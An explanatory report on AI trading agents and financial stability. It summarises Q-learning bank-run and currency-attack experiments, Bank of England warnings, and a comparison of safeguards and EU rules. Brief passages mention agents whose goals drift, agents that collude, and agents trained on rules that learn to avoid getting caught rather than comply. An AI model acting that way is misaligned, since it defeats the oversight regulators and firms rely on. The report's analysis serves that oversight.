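Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a 2026 working paper from the European Central Bank, tested whether AI investors would rush to leave a fund. The fund had 50 investors, and 30 of them could choose between taking their money out immediately and staying. To pay those who left, the fund had to sell assets at a discount, which hurt those who stayed. Leaving paid 1, and staying paid:

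payoff = 2 × θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

Here θ (theta) is the strength of the fund's investments, on a scale from 0 to 1, and W is the number of investors who leave. When θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody leaves, exactly 1 if 20 investors leave and 0.79 if 29 do. An investor should therefore stay if the others stay and leave if they leave. When θ is below 0.5, everyone should leave, and when it is above about 0.77, everyone should stay.

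The researchers first trained Q-learning agents in 25 rounds of 500,000 decisions each. The agents consistently all left when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher, although in theory both outcomes were possible on either side of that point.

Anand and colleagues then made the fund risky, so that it earned its full return with probability θ and otherwise paid nothing to agents who had stayed. The average payoff was the same as before, so the best decision did not change. But the agents now left whenever θ was below about 0.85, even at values where staying was better whatever the others did.

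The agents had learned too much from rare runs of defaults. If θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, staying is worth 1.6 on average. With the study's learning rate of 0.1, each default cuts the agent's estimate by a tenth, so five in a row would take it from 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain payoff of 1 from leaving. The chance that any five decisions all end in default is only one in 3,125, but training is long enough to give such runs many chances to occur. One good result would lift the estimate back above 1, but the agents rarely stayed to get one because, by the end of training, they were experimenting less than 1 per cent of the time.

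This resembles the learning bias that Dou and colleagues found in noisy markets, although that bias raised everyone's profits and this one made the investors worse off. Smaller losses reduced the bias here. When a default paid 0.75 instead of nothing and the average return was unchanged, the value of θ at which agents began to stay fell by about 0.2.

Small differences in information also helped, by preventing a full run. In a version without defaults, each agent received a slightly different estimate of θ. More agents left than theory predicts, but some stayed.

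The researchers also tested copies of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The risk of default hardly affected their decisions, because they compared average payoffs. But when θ was between 0.5 and 0.77, copies with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do, and only some of them left. Firms that use the same language model won't necessarily make the same trades, but their behaviour may be hard to predict.

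A falling market gives traders a similar choice, since those who sell early get a better price. For a market maker, leaving would mean no longer posting offers. The study suggests that firms could all withdraw too readily because they trained their agents in the same way, even if none had copied another's strategy. However, the Q-learning agents used tables instead of neural networks, and those that left always received the full payoff of 1, which a seller in a crash is not guaranteed. In an extension where the fund could run out of money, leaving became risky too, and the agents left even more often.

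### Simulated attacks on a currency

Hao Yang's *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises* (2024) studied two Q-learning speculators that could attack a currency that a government was holding at a fixed exchange rate. An attack cost 18 and paid θ if it succeeded, where θ is the pressure on the currency. When θ was between 0 and 100, an attack succeeded only if both speculators attacked. Yang ran 1,000 sessions for each setting.

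When θ was fixed, the agents learned to attack if it was above about 36. A speculator who expected the other to attack half the time would choose the same threshold, because half of 36 is 18, the cost of attacking. Economic theory doesn't predict a single outcome here. If θ is 50, for example, each speculator should do what the other does. In a comparable experiment that Yang cites, people settled on the crisis outcome only 12 per cent of the time.

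Yang then changed θ at random and gave each agent a private estimate of it. The table shows how high the estimate had to be before a speculator attacked, so a lower number means more attacks. The results for people come from an earlier laboratory experiment by Szkup and Trevino.

| Typical error in the estimate | Q-learning agents | Theory | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.1 | 35.9 | 22.1 |
| 1 | 35.6 | 35.9 | 27.6 |
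| 10 | 34.1 | 28.0 | 40.2 |
| 20 | 26.8 | 18.3 | 35.8 |

The agents were more cautious than people when their information was good and less cautious when it was poor. Yang concludes that giving speculators more accurate private information could make AI-driven crises less likely.

The comparison with people depends heavily on how fast the agents learn. Increasing their learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 raised their threshold with the poorest information from 26.8 to 63.2, which made them far more cautious than people. The developer's choice of learning rate can therefore reverse the finding that agents are more dangerous when information is poor.

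Yang also reports that agents "chase noise", but part of the evidence is weak. When both agents saw the same irrelevant number, they attacked regardless of its value. Agents that ignored the number might have done the same, because θ averaged 50 and a joint attack was profitable on average.

The experiment suggests that trading agents can learn to attack at the same point without communicating. The target could be any asset whose owners must sell if its price falls far enough. The experiment also suggests that a regulator would need to know how firms train their agents, because it could tell little about the risk just from knowing that they use AI. But the experiment involved only two agents in a simplified game, so it can't show how likely such an attack would be in a market with thousands of traders.

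### What the Bank of England has said

In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* reports that Hall named herding as a potential risk and said the Bank would keep monitoring how firms used AI.

Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, updated this view in June in *Agents of change*. She said the evidence suggested that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She warned that agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they responded similarly to the same triggers, especially if their goals had drifted from the original ones. According to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*, she also thought it unrealistic to rely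 on a person to oversee every action.

The Bank of England is now working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to study whether AI agents herd. Now Finance's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026) adds that the work covers possible safeguards such as circuit breakers and kill switches.

*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Two weeks later, the FPC wrote in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control individual agents and groups of them. It linked these developments mainly to cyber-attacks, operational failures and reliance on the same suppliers. The committee also considered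 how agents at different institutions might respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

These warnings are consistent with what Hall said in 2025, because he was describing the present, while the later statements about trading mostly concern what agents could do as firms use them more widely. People can also sell together without AI. According to the November report, hedge funds with a lot of borrowed money follow similar strategies in several government bond markets, and the Bank's contacts suggested that their selling had helped push up French borrowing costs.

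### What each safeguard can stop

Most of the proposed safeguards work well against one kind of failure and poorly against another.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on orders and positions | One agent makes a large mistake | Many small agents can still sell together |
| Loss limits | One firm's losses keep growing | Similar limits can force firms to sell together |
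| Kill switch | One agent misbehaves | It also removes any liquidity the agent was supplying |
| Market-wide halt | Selling causes more selling | Nobody can trade, including those who need cash |
| Tests with many agents | Harm appears only when agents interact | The real market may contain different agents |
| Training on the rulebook | An agent learns a banned strategy | Lawful sales can also deepen a crash |
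| Networks for research, simple code for trading | An unreadable policy sends unexpected orders | Simple rules can amplify a crash too |

Position limits are the best protection against a flipped decision. If an agent may own or owe at most 5,000 shares, the worst flip makes it sell 10,000, whatever its network calculates. Loss limits can do harm as well as good, as the example of the ten agents showed. A firm could reduce the danger by making its agent stop buying and sell gradually once it reaches the limit, though the firm would then risk a larger loss.

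Hall wants every trading algorithm to have a kill switch and human oversight. A person may be too slow to use the switch, since an agent that makes 1,000 decisions a second will make 10,000 in the ten seconds it takes someone to react. An automatic switch is faster, but similar switches may be triggered at the same moment.

This matters most if the agents are market makers. Suppose ten of them each bid for 100 shares at each one-cent price level. A sale of 3,000 shares uses up three levels. If eight of the agents switch off, only 200 shares remain at each level and the same sale uses up fifteen. The larger price fall might then trip the last two agents' switches.

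A market-wide halt avoids this because sellers have to stop as well. During the 2010 flash crash, prices began to recover after a five-second pause. Anand and colleagues favour halts and circuit breakers partly because they work whichever kind of AI is causing the trouble. But a fund that needs cash can't get it during a halt, and traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts. If firms leave their agents switched off when trading resumes, the order book will still be thin.

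Tests with many agents are the most direct way to look for a trader like Flo. A tester could hold the news constant, move the other agents' loss limits closer to the current price, and see whether Flo sells more. Hall recommends deliberately searching for the worst scenarios, because a network that copes with price falls of 5 and 10 per cent may still fail at 7. He also wants firms to repeat the tests, since a network can lose old behaviour when it learns something new. But a firm doesn't have its rivals' agents, so an exchange or regulator may have to run the most useful tests.

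Hall is cautiously optimistic about training agents on the rulebook, and cites a 2022 method from Anthropic for training a language model to follow written principles. An agent that only outputs order sizes can't read a rulebook, so its developers would have to turn the rules into a score, much as Byrd did to discourage spoofing. Hall warns that an agent might learn to avoid getting caught rather than to comply. A rulebook would also do little about Val, whose sales might all be legal.

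Hall understood the last safeguard in the table to be in use in 2024. It resembles the learned forecasts that feed hand-written rules at many firms. A manager can read those rules and work out when the program will sell. But the large seller in the flash crash also followed a readable rule, and several firms might discover the same signal. If a manager chooses a complex network and the extra complexity causes harm, Hall thinks that manager should be responsible.

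### What EU law requires

MiFID II and RTS 6 already demand several of these safeguards:

- Before a firm launches or substantially updates an algorithm, it must check that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it works in stressed markets. Testing must take place separately from live trading.
- The firm must set limits in advance on the launch, such as how many assets the algorithm may trade and how large its orders and positions may be.
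- Once a year, the firm must test its systems with twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.
- The firm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on any or all trading venues.
- Exchanges must be able to halt trading when prices move sharply in a short time.

These rules suit ordinary software failures better than learned strategies. Doubling the number of messages shows whether the computers can cope, but not whether the agent would make a crash worse. The kill function cancels orders but leaves the firm with whatever it has already bought. RTS 6 doesn't require a firm to test its agent against other firms' agents. MiFID II requires firms with market-making strategies to keep quoting for a set part of the day, but exempts them in exceptional circumstances, which may be when the market most needs their quotes.

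The EU's AI Act adds little, because its list of high-risk uses covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance but not trading. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, but it did not propose adding trading to the list. The Act separately requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on their models, which could help a firm whose trading agent uses a language model.

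Azzutti (2024), in *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are potentially better than those MiFID II sets for trading algorithms, and that trading law should adopt a similar approach. High-risk systems must keep automatic logs, allow human oversight and resist inputs designed to cause errors. These duties would help with flipped decisions and with investigating harmful trades.

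These safeguards would do less to stop agents from selling together, because they apply to one system at a time. Ten firms could each pass every test and still have agents that all sell at the same price. A regulator would have to compare the firms to notice this. Anand and colleagues recommend that regulators collect data on the types of AI that investors use and how they train it, and include those differences in stress tests.
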